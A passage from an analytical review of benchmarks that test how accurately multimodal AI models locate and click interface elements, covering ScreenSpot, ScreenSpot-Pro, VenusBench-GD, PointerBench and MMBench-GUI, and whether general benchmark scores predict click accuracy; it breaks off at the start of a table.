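Demand for click tests was also limited because many early agents never produced coordinates. Cheng and colleagues describe several approaches from 2023. Some developers gave ChatGPT or GPT-4 the HTML of a web page and asked it what to do. The agent for Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks, searched the HTML for the target element in two stages. Another agent operated websites by writing programs. In all of these, the model identified an element and the browser already had its position. Even agents that showed GPT-4V a screenshot usually needed extra data about the interface.

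Accessibility trees allowed the same shortcut outside the browser, and Set-of-Mark offered a version of it for images. Set-of-Mark came out in October 2023, three months after MMBench, so it can't have influenced the benchmark's original design, but it may have made the lack of a click test less urgent afterwards.

These shortcuts were unreliable, and researchers on accessibility had already measured one of the gaps. In the Android apps that Li and colleagues examined, the following elements had no text that a screen reader could announce:

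- 95% of floating action buttons, the round buttons that many apps use for their main function
- 83% of image views
- 57% of image buttons
- more than half of the switches and check boxes

Almost a quarter of the screens had no labels. On these screens, an agent that depended on labels could locate a button but not tell that it opened the settings. Li and colleagues also found that context could matter as much as appearance. Two apps had nearly identical magnifying glass icons, but one was for searching contacts and the other for searching music.

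Wichers and colleagues tested how well a model could find elements on a web page from an image of the page, from words and their positions extracted by a text recognition program, or from both. The model found the right element 28% of the time from the words alone, 27% from the image alone and 40% from both. The text helped, but it left out information that was visible on the screen.

Early agents' use of text is well documented, but its effect on the broad benchmarks is a guess. The benchmarks' designers were thinking mainly about models that answer questions and may not have considered agents at all.

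### What counted as general ability

The best evidence for why interface tasks were left out is what benchmark developers wrote about scope. In the August 2023 version of the MMBench paper, Liu and colleagues start from human cognition, in which perception gathers information from the senses, reasoning draws conclusions from it, and the two together form the basis of most real-world tasks. They class each of MMBench's 20 abilities as either perception or reasoning. They also criticise earlier datasets for testing specific tasks, and say that MMBench measures abilities instead. On this view, operating software is a task that a model with good perception and reasoning should be able to learn.

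They called their list an initial version and promised to extend it. Version 1.1 added questions but no ability concerned with software.

The survey by Fu and colleagues, who come from the teams behind MME, MMBench and LLaVA, is even more explicit. They describe the main purpose of multimodal models as building chatbots that answer people's questions about perception and reasoning. They write that the models were still at an early stage and had few business applications, and that "consequently" most evaluations looked at fundamental capabilities instead of performance in real applications. They list "UI understanding and manipulation" among the commercially relevant areas that lacked tests.

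Here the people responsible for some of the main benchmarks come close to admitting the gap. But the statement dates from November 2024, more than a year after MMBench, and describes the field in general. It doesn't show that anyone considered interface questions in 2023 and decided against them.

The focus on general ability also only partly explains the omission. It accounts for the lack of a category called "using software", but not for the lack of interface images, since perception and reasoning can be tested on almost any image. MMBench has questions about celebrities and kitchen tools, and it could have included menus and icons under the same headings. The choice of pictures was partly habit. Fu and colleagues note that text recognition, celebrities and scenes appear in both MME and MMBench, and that reusing existing datasets is perhaps the most popular way to build a benchmark. Authors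 who borrow each other's categories and images tend to repeat the same omissions.

Interface tasks were most likely left out because the authors had a chatbot in mind and chose their questions accordingly. They had little reason to reconsider, because images were coarse and models couldn't follow instructions. Few people were asking for other kinds of questions, since agents worked from text.

### How long the gap lasted

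Cheng and colleagues released ScreenSpot, a separate test of grounding, in January 2024, only six months after MMBench. They said that existing evaluations had paid too little attention to this skill. Some of them worked at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had also led the work on MMBench. Broad benchmarks were slower to add interface tasks. MMT-Bench included some multiple-choice questions about screens, and MEGA-Bench included a few coordinate tasks.

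Commercial products came later. Anthropic released a test version of computer use for Claude in October 2024, OpenAI followed with an agent called Operator in January 2025, and Google released a computer-use version of Gemini 2.5 in October 2025. Grounding tests also became harder in 2025 with ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software where the targets are often tiny.

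| Date | Tests and methods | Products |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | MMBench | |
| October 2023 | Set-of-Mark | |
| January 2024 | ScreenSpot | |
| April 2024 | MMT-Bench; OSWorld | |
| October 2024 | MEGA-Bench | Anthropic's computer use |
| January 2025 | | OpenAI's Operator |
| Early 2025 | ScreenSpot-Pro | |
| July 2025 | MMBench-GUI | |
| October 2025 | | Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use |
| 2026 | MMBench-GUI at CVPR, a computer vision conference | |

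ScreenSpot, the first grounding test, came nine months before Anthropic's release, so these products didn't prompt it. Researchers building agents had already run into the problem. The products probably increased demand for the later tests, because companies were now selling a skill that the usual benchmarks didn't measure. MMBench-GUI appeared nine months after Anthropic's release and two years after the original MMBench.

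## Static tests of GUI grounding and how scores have risen

The grounding tests developed alongside the broad benchmarks are static. The model receives one screenshot and one instruction and gives one position, and nothing on the screen changes afterwards. These tests need no running software, so they are easy to repeat. A low score usually means the model has trouble finding things rather than planning. Scores have risen fast. In January 2024, the best general model in the first such test found about one target in six on everyday apps and websites. By September 2026, the leading one found more than nine in ten in professional software, on much larger screenshots.

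### How the main tests are built

For ScreenSpot, Cheng and colleagues had annotators capture more than 600 screens from iOS, Android, macOS, Windows and the web and write about 1,200 instructions. On phones and desktops they chose common apps and operations. The web screens came from WebArena, a set of working websites built for testing agents, and covered shopping, forums, software development and online tools. The team wanted material that wasn't in existing training data. They sorted the targets into two groups, text elements and icons or widgets, and reported a score for each.

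ScreenSpot-v2 came out later in 2024 with the model OS-Atlas. It keeps ScreenSpot's design and corrects many of the labels. Its instructions average only four words, about enough to name a button or say what it does.

ScreenSpot-Pro, from early 2025, moved the task to professional software. According to LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot Pro*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, experts annotated authentic high-resolution images, whereas earlier tests concentrated on cropped screenshots of consumer apps. The benchmark's own website, the *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* (2025), lists 23 programs and three operating systems, with the number of targets in each. They add up as follows:

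| Group | Examples | Icons | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development (5 programs) | Visual Studio Code, PyCharm | 145 | 154 |
| Creative work (7) | Photoshop, Blender | 143 | 198 |
| Engineering (4) | AutoCAD, SolidWorks | 64 | 197 |
| Science and statistics (4) | MATLAB, Stata | 110 | 144 |
| Office (3) | Word, Excel | 53 | 177 |
| Operating systems (3) | Windows, macOS, Linux | 89 | 107 |
| Total | | 604 | 977 |

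Each of the 1,581 targets counts equally towards the overall score. Text makes up 62% of them, so a model that found every text target and missed every icon would still score 62%. Only 50 targets are on Linux, and some of the software is old, such as Photoshop 2020 and SolidWorks 2018.

The largest screenshots measure 6016 by 3384 pixels, almost ten times as many pixels as a 1920 by 1080 screen. The 24-pixel gear icon from the notification settings page would fill one part in 35,000 of such an image, compared with one in 3,600 on the smaller screen. If the application shrank the image to a width of 1456 pixels, the gear would end up six pixels wide. (Programs on these displays often draw their icons with more pixels, which reduces the problem somewhat.)

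OSWorld-G has only 564 examples, from eight desktop programs. Its screens come from agents' attempts at OSWorld tasks, so they show software in use. According to Sacco and colleagues, the test divides grounding into recognising elements, matching text, reasoning about layout and precise manipulation. It also includes a few instructions that can't be carried out.

UI-Vision tests models on screens that trained annotators captured from 83 desktop applications. Models have to find single elements, locate parts of the layout, and predict actions. Of the benchmark's 8,227 queries, 5,479 are about single elements.

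In *VenusBench-GD*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the screens, targets and instructions in these tests and in their own, which allows a fairly direct comparison.

| Test | Element targets | Source of screens | Screenshot size in pixels | Smallest and largest target, as a share of the screen | Average instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 1,272 | Phone, desktop and web | 362 × 313 to 2880 × 1800 | 0.018% to 72% | 4.1 words |
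| ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,581 | Professional desktop software | 1920 × 1080 to 6016 × 3384 | 0.0017% to 4.7% | 4.6 words |
| OSWorld-G | 564 | Agents' runs on a desktop | 1280 × 720 to 1920 × 1080 | 0.0006% to 79% | 6.4 words |
| UI-Vision | 5,479 | Desktop software | 1092 × 614 to 3360 × 2036 | 0% to 3.1% | 8.3 words |
| VenusBench-GD | 6,166 | Phone, desktop and web | 320 × 242 to 5120 × 2880 | 0.0027% to 35% | 10.1 words |

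The gear fills about 0.028% of its screen. Relative to the screen, the smallest target in ScreenSpot-v2 is slightly smaller than the gear, and the smallest in ScreenSpot-Pro is about a sixteenth of the gear's size. But a test can contain one tiny target and many large ones. OSWorld-G has the smallest confirmed target in the table, but also one that covers most of the screen. The zero for UI-Vision must be a rounding effect or a faulty box. The upper limits are more informative. No target in ScreenSpot-Pro or UI-Vision covers a twentieth of the screen, so neither test has any really easy targets.

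The newer tests also have longer instructions, which can describe the target's position, appearance or purpose. A longer instruction isn't always harder, since the extra words can help to identify the target. ScreenSpot-Pro's instructions are almost as short as those of ScreenSpot-v2, and its difficulty comes from the screens.

### From one in six to nine in ten

GPT-4V was the strongest general model in the original ScreenSpot results, and its scores are now mainly of historical interest. It did best on phones, where targets tend to be large relative to the screen, and worst on web pages. SeeClick, with 9.6 billion parameters, did much better everywhere. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.)

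| Screen | GPT-4V, text | GPT-4V, icons and widgets | SeeClick, text | SeeClick, icons and widgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 22.6% | 24.5% | 78.0% | 52.0% |
| Desktop | 20.2% | 11.8% | 72.2% | 30.0% |
| Web | 9.2% | 8.8% | 55.7% | 32.5% |

GPT-4V averaged 16.2% across the six result columns, compared with SeeClick's 53.4%. Training on interfaces helped much more with text than with icons. CogAgent, another model designed for interfaces, found 67% to 74% of text elements but only 20% to 29% of icons and widgets. Fuyu, a third, found 41% of text elements and 1.3% of icons on phones. A model can often match words in the instruction to a text element, but it has to interpret an icon.

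Within two years, this kind of test had become too easy. Zhou and colleagues put the best ScreenSpot-v2 scores at nearly 95%, which leaves little room to distinguish good models.

ScreenSpot-Pro made grounding tests hard again for a while. When it appeared, general models scored below 2%, and the best model overall, the specialist OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9%. By the end of 2025, Zhou and colleagues had reported 54.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a fairly small general model with open weights.

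The latest figures come from OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. All are for runs without tools, so the models couldn't crop the image or analyse it with code.

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro, no tools |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% |

Astra missed about 115 of the 1,581 targets, compared with about 365 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's misses may be due to faulty labels, so the highest achievable score could be a little below 100%. The Claude score comes from Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Using Mythos 5 in place of Fable 5 probably makes little difference, because safeguards against misuse in biology or cybersecurity shouldn't affect the ability to find a button. OpenAI lists no ScreenSpot-Pro score for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash or for Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable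 5.1.

Scores from runs with tools shouldn't be ranked alongside scores from runs without them. LLM Stats once ranked GPT-5.2 first among 20 models with 86.3%, nine points above the newer GPT-5.6 Sol's score. A real decline that large is unlikely, and a difference in tools would be the most obvious explanation. Tools can have that large an effect. *Section 6*, a summary of the capabilities chapter in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests in which models could crop images and run Python code on them. On questions about figures from biology papers, these tools raised Mythos Preview from 79.7% to 89.0% and Opus 4.6 from 58.5% to 75.1%. Cropping should help at least as much with a tiny icon on a 6016-pixel screenshot. Agents may well have such tools in practice, so scores with tools are also useful, as long as they are labeled.

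Developers now seem to be dropping ScreenSpot-Pro. Anthropic included a section on it in the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but not in the card for Fable 5.1 three months later. The later card does include OSWorld 2.0, in which an agent carries out whole tasks. The August 2026 model card for Qwen3.8-27B also has no static grounding test, and covers computer, browser and phone use with three interactive benchmarks. The likely reason is that the best model already scores 93% on ScreenSpot-Pro, so the test no longer makes a new model look much better than an old one. Dropping it makes progress on clicking alone harder to follow, because an interactive score also depends on everything else an agent does.

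### General models against specialist grounders

SeeClick beat GPT-4V by 37 points in 2024, and for some time afterwards developers who needed accurate clicks had good reason to use a specialist grounding model. VenusBench-GD, published in December 2025, showed that the specialists' advantage was shrinking on simple instructions.

The benchmark covers 97 apps, websites and desktop programs, with screens in English and Chinese. Its "basic" instructions identify an element by type or text, by position relative to other elements, or by appearance, as in "the icon shaped like a hot air balloon". Two kinds of "advanced" instruction ask for more:

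- Functional instructions give only a purpose, such as turning on the device's GPS.
- Reasoning instructions require a comparison or calculation, such as finding the ticket with the third-highest price and the latest departure.

A third kind of advanced item refers to elements that don't exist. The results below are a selection. The basic score is the average over all three kinds of basic instruction.

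| Model | Type | Parameters | Basic | Functional | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 8 billion | 77.0% | 47.7% | 24.8% |
| Holo1.5-7B | Specialist | 7 billion | 70.5% | 55.0% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | General | 30 billion | 79.1% | 61.9% | 30.2% |
| GTA1-32B | Specialist | 32 billion | 78.9% | 67.1% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | General | 72 billion | 75.8% | 50.1% | 31.4% |
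| UI-Venus-Ground-72B | Specialist | 72 billion | 83.1% | 68.9% | 46.2% |
| Holo1.5-72B | Specialist | 72 billion | 85.2% | 69.4% | 40.4% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that general models match or surpass specialists on basic grounding. This holds for models of about 8 and 30 billion parameters, but among the largest models the specialists were still ahead, although the general model of that size belonged to an older Qwen generation. Specialists have a clearer lead on functional and reasoning instructions, but not in every case. Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model half the size of the one in the first row, scored 55.4% on functional instructions, slightly more than Holo1.5-7B.

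The specialists' advantage on instructions that need more thought is a little surprising, since reasoning is supposed to be a strength of general models. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the specialists' knowledge of interfaces. A model trained on thousands of toolbars can better predict what the buttons do.

Two features of the benchmark could have affected the comparison. The team started with about 28,000 labeled elements for the basic tasks and kept 3,459 instructions, partly by using leading GUI grounding models to remove items that were too easy. If those models were specialists, the filter removed the items that specialists do best on, which would make general models look relatively stronger. On the other hand, the benchmark comes from Ant Group's Venus Team, which also developed UI-Venus-Ground-72B, the model with the highest overall score. Small differences between general and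 specialist models are therefore weak evidence that either group is better, though neither point shows that the results are wrong.

"General models" in this finding also means mainly the Qwen family. On basic instructions, the closed models scored only 19.1% (Claude Sonnet 4), 10.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 6.6% (GPT-4o). Some of these failures may reflect coordinate frames rather than poor visual perception, but they show that being a large general model was not enough to do well in 2025.

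### The general models take the lead

PointerBench, from October 2026, gives a very different picture of the closed models. Sacco and colleagues tested 37 general systems and 39 specialist configurations on 1,500 examples, divided equally into three parts:

- *Sheets* has spreadsheet cells, headers, borders, corners and the thin handles for resizing rows and columns.
- *Text* has words, single characters, punctuation marks, cursor positions and passages in documents. Half of the examples are in English, and the rest are in German, French, Spanish, Italian and Dutch.
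- *Pro* has five targets from each of 100 professional applications.

Software generated all the screens, including those of the professional applications, so the position of each box is exact, down to a gap between two letters. The generated screens may be tidier than the ones people work with, which makes the test somewhat less realistic. All the screenshots are also only 1024 by 768 pixels, so the benchmark tests a model's handling of large images less than ScreenSpot-Pro does. The targets are still small. The median Text target fills 0.0286% of the screen, almost exactly the gear's share, compared with 0.129% in Pro and 0.215% in Sheets.

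| Model | Type | Sheets | Text | Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | General | 97.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General | 98.8% | 63.2% | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 97.8% | 53.4% | 82.0% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with MVP | Listed as specialist | 68.4% | 34.0% | 75.4% | 59.3% |
| GTA1-32B | Specialist | 65.0% | 29.6% | 70.2% | 54.9% |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | Specialist | 64.2% | 25.8% | 73.6% | 54.5% |

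Claude Fable 5 is 24 points ahead of the best specialist configuration, which is actually a general model, Qwen3-VL-32B, combined with *Multi-View Prediction* (MVP). MVP has the model answer on several altered views of the screenshot and then combines the answers. Without MVP, the model averages 50.7%. MVP adds a similar amount to the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, raising it from 42.9% to 51.2%.

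GTA1-32B is the best model with specialist training, but it beats the plain Qwen3-VL-32B by only four points. OpenCUA-32B and ScaleCUA-32B, two other specialists of the same size, do no better than the plain model. Specialist training helps smaller models more. MAI-UI-8B and UI-Venus-1.5-8B both score about 51%, eight points above Qwen3-VL-8B.

GTA1-7B scored seven points above Qwen3-VL-8B on PointerBench, after scoring 12 points below it on basic instructions in VenusBench-GD. Most of its lead on PointerBench comes from spreadsheets and documents, and the two models are nearly level on professional applications. The ranking of specialist and general models of similar size therefore depends a good deal on what they have to click.

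The Claude and GPT models lead by too much for such details to explain. They also lead on the 366 Text items that require only a point, where Fable 5 found about 75% of the targets and Qwen3-VL-32B with MVP about 46%, so the gap isn't due to the passages that call for a box, which many specialists can't give. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of general training, because the specialists have between 2 and 32 billion parameters, while the closed models had time to reason before answering and are probably much larger. Specialists remain fairly close on ordinary controls. UI-Venus-2-9B, with only 9 billion parameters, was nine points behind Fable 5 on Pro, so it could still be a sensible choice for a developer who wants a small, cheap model to do the clicking for a separate planner.

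Some general models do poorly at this. Grok 4.5 averaged 10.2% and Kimi K2.5 averaged 5.7%. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max have even lower official scores, but mostly because they answered in the wrong coordinate frame.

One team ran all the general models with the same prompt, so the results also show how recent the improvement is. GPT-5 averaged 23.0%, GPT-5.4 46.2%, GPT-5.5 59.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 77.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 61.8%, Opus 4.8 68.9% and Opus 5 81.1%.

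Some of the gain comes from letting models reason before they answer. GPT-5.6 Luna, a sibling of Sol, scored 51.6% with reasoning switched off and 70.8% at the low setting, and Sol rose from 67.5% to 77.3%. But more reasoning isn't always better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost two points between no reasoning and the low setting, then gained five at the medium one. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored eight points below the ordinary version on ScreenSpot-Pro. Counting rows in a spreadsheet may well require some reasoning, but the extra time doesn't help if a model looks at a labeled button and then decides against clicking it.

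### What an average hides

Fable 5 looks almost perfect on spreadsheets but rather unreliable in documents, so its average of 83.2% doesn't reflect its performance on either. Its performance varies just as much within each part.

In Sheets, Fable 5 found every cell, header and coloured area, but its accuracy fell to 91.4% across all edges and to 78.1% on the handles for changing row height. Specialist models have more trouble with the grid. UI-Venus-2-9B found 89% to 100% of cells and headers but only 3% of targets described by their distance from another cell, such as a number of rows down and columns across, apparently because it can't work out a position by counting. Fable 5 found 98.3% of all relative targets.

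Text shows the steepest decline.

| Target in Text | Examples | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3-VL-32B with MVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 112 | 90.2% | 76.8% | 69.6% |
| Labels of controls | 17 | 82.4% | 100.0% | 76.5% |
| Punctuation marks | 23 | 78.3% | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| Single characters | 27 | 70.4% | 48.1% | 18.5% |
| Cursor positions | 187 | 64.7% | 51.9% | 34.2% |
| Passages and form fields (boxes) | 134 | 56.0% | 30.6% | 0.0% |

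Some of these groups are so small that the order of the middle rows could easily be different in a larger test. With 23 punctuation marks, for example, one click changes the score by more than four points. The gap between words and cursor positions is more reliable. Among cursor positions, models did better at the start of a line or at either end of a paragraph, where white space marks the position. No model exceeded 50% on positions directly before, after or between words. Fable 5 scored 69.6% on both the English and the non-English examples, so language does not explain the difficulty.

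The mix of targets determines much of the Text score. Cursor positions and boxes make up 64% of the examples and are also the hardest. Fable 5 would have scored near 90% on a test that used the same documents but had mostly words as targets. Which score is more relevant depends on the work. An agent that fills in web forms rarely has to place the cursor between two letters, but one that corrects contracts may have to do so constantly. The second agent could sometimes use the keyboard instead, which a test of pointing doesn't allow.

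In professional applications, icons are still the main difficulty, as they were for GPT-4V and SeeClick. Sacco and colleagues found that four leading models, Fable 5, Opus 5, Sol and Luna, located 89% to 93% of text elements, 81% to 86% of other controls, such as sliders and tabs, and only 70% to 75% of icons. Icons made up 38% of the examples but 57.3% of the failures (215 of 375). The researchers interpret this as trouble understanding what icons mean. That seems plausible, but size may also contribute. Toolbar icons tend to be small, and across the benchmark, models were on average 10.7 points more accurate on the largest quarter of targets than on the smallest.

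The gap between the leading models also differs between the two professional tests. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score 82.4% and 82.0% on PointerBench Pro, but Fable 5 leads by more than ten points on ScreenSpot-Pro. One possible reason is resolution, since PointerBench uses small screenshots, while ScreenSpot-Pro requires models to keep track of detail in very large ones. The tests also use different software and settings, so this is only a guess. Either way, a developer whose agent runs on large monitors would learn more from ScreenSpot-Pro, even though PointerBench is newer.

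### What a single click leaves out

A good score on these tests is solid evidence that a model can locate a target that someone has named. Locating targets used to be the obvious weak point of general models, but the best of them have largely overcome it for ordinary buttons and labels.

In a typical static test, though, the model would only have to find the advanced settings on the notification settings page, which leaves out the planner's work. The functional and reasoning instructions in VenusBench-GD require the model to do some of that work, and accuracy drops sharply. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 77% on basic instructions but 25% on reasoning ones. Even then, the target is visible on the screen and one click completes the task. The model never has to decide whether to open a menu, scroll down or stop and ask the user.

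Static accuracy can't simply be converted into a success rate for longer tasks either. If a task took ten clicks, each with a 92.7% chance of success, and a single miss ruined it, the agent would finish only 47% of the time. Real tasks differ from this calculation in both directions. Most of their targets are easier than those in ScreenSpot-Pro, and an agent that opens the wrong menu can close it, though it may not notice the mistake. A static test ends before the next screenshot, so a missed click scores zero whether or not the model would have noticed it.

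## Whether general scores predict GUI scores

GPT-4V scored 74.3% on MMBench, but Cheng and colleagues found that it scored only 16.2% on ScreenSpot. A model can do well on a broad benchmark and miss most of the buttons it is asked to click. The two kinds of score could still be related. GPT-4V clicked more accurately than the other general models that Cheng and colleagues tested. If models that score higher on MMBench also tend to score higher on ScreenSpot, a developer could use MMBench scores to choose a model for clicking, even if every model clicked badly.

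Few sources report results for the same models on both general and GUI benchmarks. The available results suggest that general scores help separate weak general-purpose models from strong ones, but are of little use for predicting which of several good models will be best at clicking. They are least useful for predicting the GUI scores of specialist models.

### Two tests on the same screenshots

MMBench-GUI comes closest to a controlled comparison. Haodong Duan, a lead author of MMBench, also worked on it. Level 1 has 3,582 multiple-choice questions about what screens show, divided equally into easy, medium and hard. Level 2 has 3,574 instructions that each require a click. Wang and colleagues reused the Level 1 screenshots for Level 2, partly to study how the two abilities relate.

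Claude 3.7 wrote the Level 1 questions, with four to six options each, and two OpenAI models checked and corrected them. Wang and colleagues then had people inspect a sample of 900. The reviewers kept about 86% unchanged, edited 5% and discarded 9%, mostly because the question was ambiguous or had several plausible answers. The questions outside the sample probably contain similar faults.

Level 1 scores also have an unusual scale, because a correct answer among *m* options earns only (*m* − 1)/*m* points. With four to six options per question, a perfect model would score between 75 and 83.3. InternVL3-72B's score of 79.2 on the easy questions would then mean that it answered at least 95% of them correctly. Its printed score on easy iOS questions is 83.57, which is above the maximum, so either some questions have more than six options or the team calculated the scores in another way.

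The correction applies to all models in the same way, so it should hardly change their ranking. However, it makes subtracting a Level 2 score from a Level 1 score meaningless.

| Model | Level 1, easy | Rank | Level 2 | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-72B | 79.2 | 1 | 72.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen-Max-VL | 68.2 | 2 | 58.0 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0 | 3 | 41.8 | 4 | 1 |
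| GPT-4o | 60.2 | 4 | 2.9 | 6 | 4 |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 40.2 | 5 | 74.3 | 1 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 | 39.1 | 6 | 4.7 | 5 | 1 |

UI-TARS-72B-DPO is a specialist for interfaces, and the other five are general models.

### What six models can show

Spearman's rank correlation, like Kendall's tau, measures how far two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. For *n* models without ties, the formula is

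ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The squared differences in the table add up to 24, so ρ = 1 − 144/210, or about 0.31. With the medium or hard questions in place of the easy ones, it is about 0.26. Either value would be a weak relationship, and six models are too few to establish even that. If the two rankings had nothing to do with each other, chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.31 or more about 28% of the time.

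The result also depends heavily on which models are included. The near-zero Level 2 scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 look suspicious, since Anthropic was already offering Claude for computer use, and a mismatch of coordinate frames can turn good clicks into misses. At least one other result in the benchmark is similarly odd. The specialist model InfiGUI-G1-7B scored 27.6%, while the 3B version scored 72.9%. Without GPT-4o and Claude, the four remaining models have squared rank differences of 1, 1, 1 and 9, and the correlation becomes 1 − 72/60 = −0.2.

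Leaving out UI-TARS instead has the opposite effect. The five general models rank in the same order on both levels, except that GPT-4o and Claude swap the last two places, which gives a correlation of 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Agreement this close would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, though that figure is weaker evidence because the model to drop was chosen after seeing the results. The low overall correlation is thus almost entirely due to UI-TARS, a specialist that clicked better than any other model in the table but answered questions about the same screens badly.

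Some of that contrast may come from the scoring. On the hard questions, UI-TARS scored 58.1 for Android but 19.9 for the web, which is barely above chance. Wang and colleagues mention that they couldn't reliably extract an answer from some models' replies, and a model trained to output clicks may well have trouble answering with a letter. Claude 3.7's Level 1 score of 39.1 is even stranger, because it corresponds to getting only about half of the easy questions right, and Claude 3.7 wrote the first version of the questions and their answers. The checkers will have changed some answers, but they are unlikely to have changed that many.

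MMBench-GUI doesn't settle whether general scores predict GUI scores, even though two of its tests use the same screenshots. Level 1 is also closer to clicking than MMBench is, because all its questions are about screens. A benchmark of mostly photographs and charts would probably predict Level 2 scores less well.

### Newer models with both kinds of score

Reports on newer models sometimes list broad benchmarks beside ScreenSpot-Pro. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists both MMBench and ScreenSpot-Pro scores for four mid-sized versions of the model, and their order on the two tests is nearly reversed. The version with the best MMBench score, 89.5%, found 57.1% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, while a version with 86.1% on MMBench found 60.5%. A three-point lead on MMBench is therefore a poor guide to which model will click more accurately, although gaps of about three points are too small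 to show that being good at one task makes a model worse at the other. The table has no interface scores for competing models, so it can't be used to compare companies.

In a rough comparison that combines sources, GPT-5 did better than Qwen3-VL on exam questions but much worse at pointing. According to the same report, GPT-5 scored 84.2% on MMMU, a benchmark of college exam questions, while Alibaba's largest Qwen3-VL model scored 80.6%. On PointerBench, GPT-5 averaged 23.0%, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 42.9%.

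The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), by Alibaba's MAI-UI Team, has more systematic results. The team tested its own interface agent, a general Qwen model and several specialist models on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. The report also lists ScreenSpot-Pro scores for five of these models, all measured without zooming in.

| Model | Type | MMMU-Pro | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | General | 73.5% | 68.4% |
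| Qwen-UI-Agent (27B) | Interface agent built on a general model | 72.4% | 76.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Instruct | Specialist | 39.5% | 72.9% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B-A3B | Specialist | 32.4% | 69.6% |
| OpenCUA-72B | Specialist | 31.0% | 60.8% |

The rank correlation for these five models is 0.4, but this is again too few models for the figure to mean much. Comparing individual pairs is more informative. UI-Venus is 41 points behind Qwen3.5-27B on MMMU-Pro's exam questions but one point ahead at finding targets, so their MMMU-Pro scores are a poor guide to how well each one clicks.

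Scores on two click tests, ScreenSpot-Pro and UI-Vision, correlate much more strongly with each other. The same report gives both scores for 18 models, and their rank correlation works out to about 0.82. Many of the 18 are different sizes of the same model, which probably raises the figure, since larger versions tend to do better on everything. Still, it shows roughly how strong a useful correlation would be.

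Models' rankings carry over between tests better than their scores do. Qwen3.5-27B found 68.4% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro but only 46.6% in UI-Vision. *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (2026) reports gaps of more than 20 points between these tests for many recent models and links them to ScreenSpot-Pro's earlier release and greater visibility. Developers may have prepared their models for the better-known test, but the tests also differ in software and screen resolution.

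### Larger samples

Researchers have studied correlations between benchmarks in much larger sets of results, but few of those sets include a test of clicking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. These figures suggest that a good score on almost any test is a fair sign of good scores on other tests.

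Such correlations depend heavily on the range of models compared, as Epoch AI points out. If a sample runs from GPT-2 to the models of 2025, nearly every benchmark will rank the new models above the old ones. But developers rarely consider models as old as GPT-2, and the same benchmarks may rank models released within a few months of each other in different orders.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, found a similar effect inside MMBench. They measured how closely model rankings on its different abilities correlated, separately for the 50 best and the 50 worst models. Among the worst, most pairs of abilities had correlations above 0.6. A weak model tends to be weak at everything, and its abilities improve together. The correlations were noticeably lower among the best models, which had mastered the basics and differed in what else they could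 do. If even the abilities within MMBench are less correlated among the best models, its total score is unlikely to predict precisely how well those models click.

Zhang and colleagues studied redundant questions using 18 benchmarks, none of which tests GUI grounding, and they warn that specialised tests need their own analysis. They also compared 37 models' scores on four tests of mathematics with pictures and found that the correlations between the tests were not particularly strong, so tests of the same subject may rank models differently.

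*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (Ok, Kang and Lee, 2026) does include interfaces. It tested 30 models on 43 benchmarks and sorted the benchmarks into 18 categories, including GUI and web understanding. Five underlying dimensions accounted for more than 95% of the variation in scores, measured by the squared singular values of the score table. Much of what the 18 categories measure therefore overlaps, and a small selection of questions can reproduce the overall ranking of the models.

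This result doesn't show that a separate GUI test is redundant. One of the five dimensions could reflect interface skills. The researchers also describe the scores as standardised for each model. If that means across the categories, part of the overlap only reflects that some categories are harder than others for every model. Ok and colleagues also aimed to preserve the ranking by average score. One category out of 18 has little influence on that ranking, so a short test can predict the average well and still predict the GUI scores badly.

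Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives a hint that computer use does separate from other visual skills. The analysis used principal components, which are weighted sums of benchmark scores chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component accounts for about half the variance and has positive weights on all the leading benchmarks, so it looks like general capability. The second describes what models are good or bad at once general capability is taken out:

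| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight on the second component |
|---|---|---|
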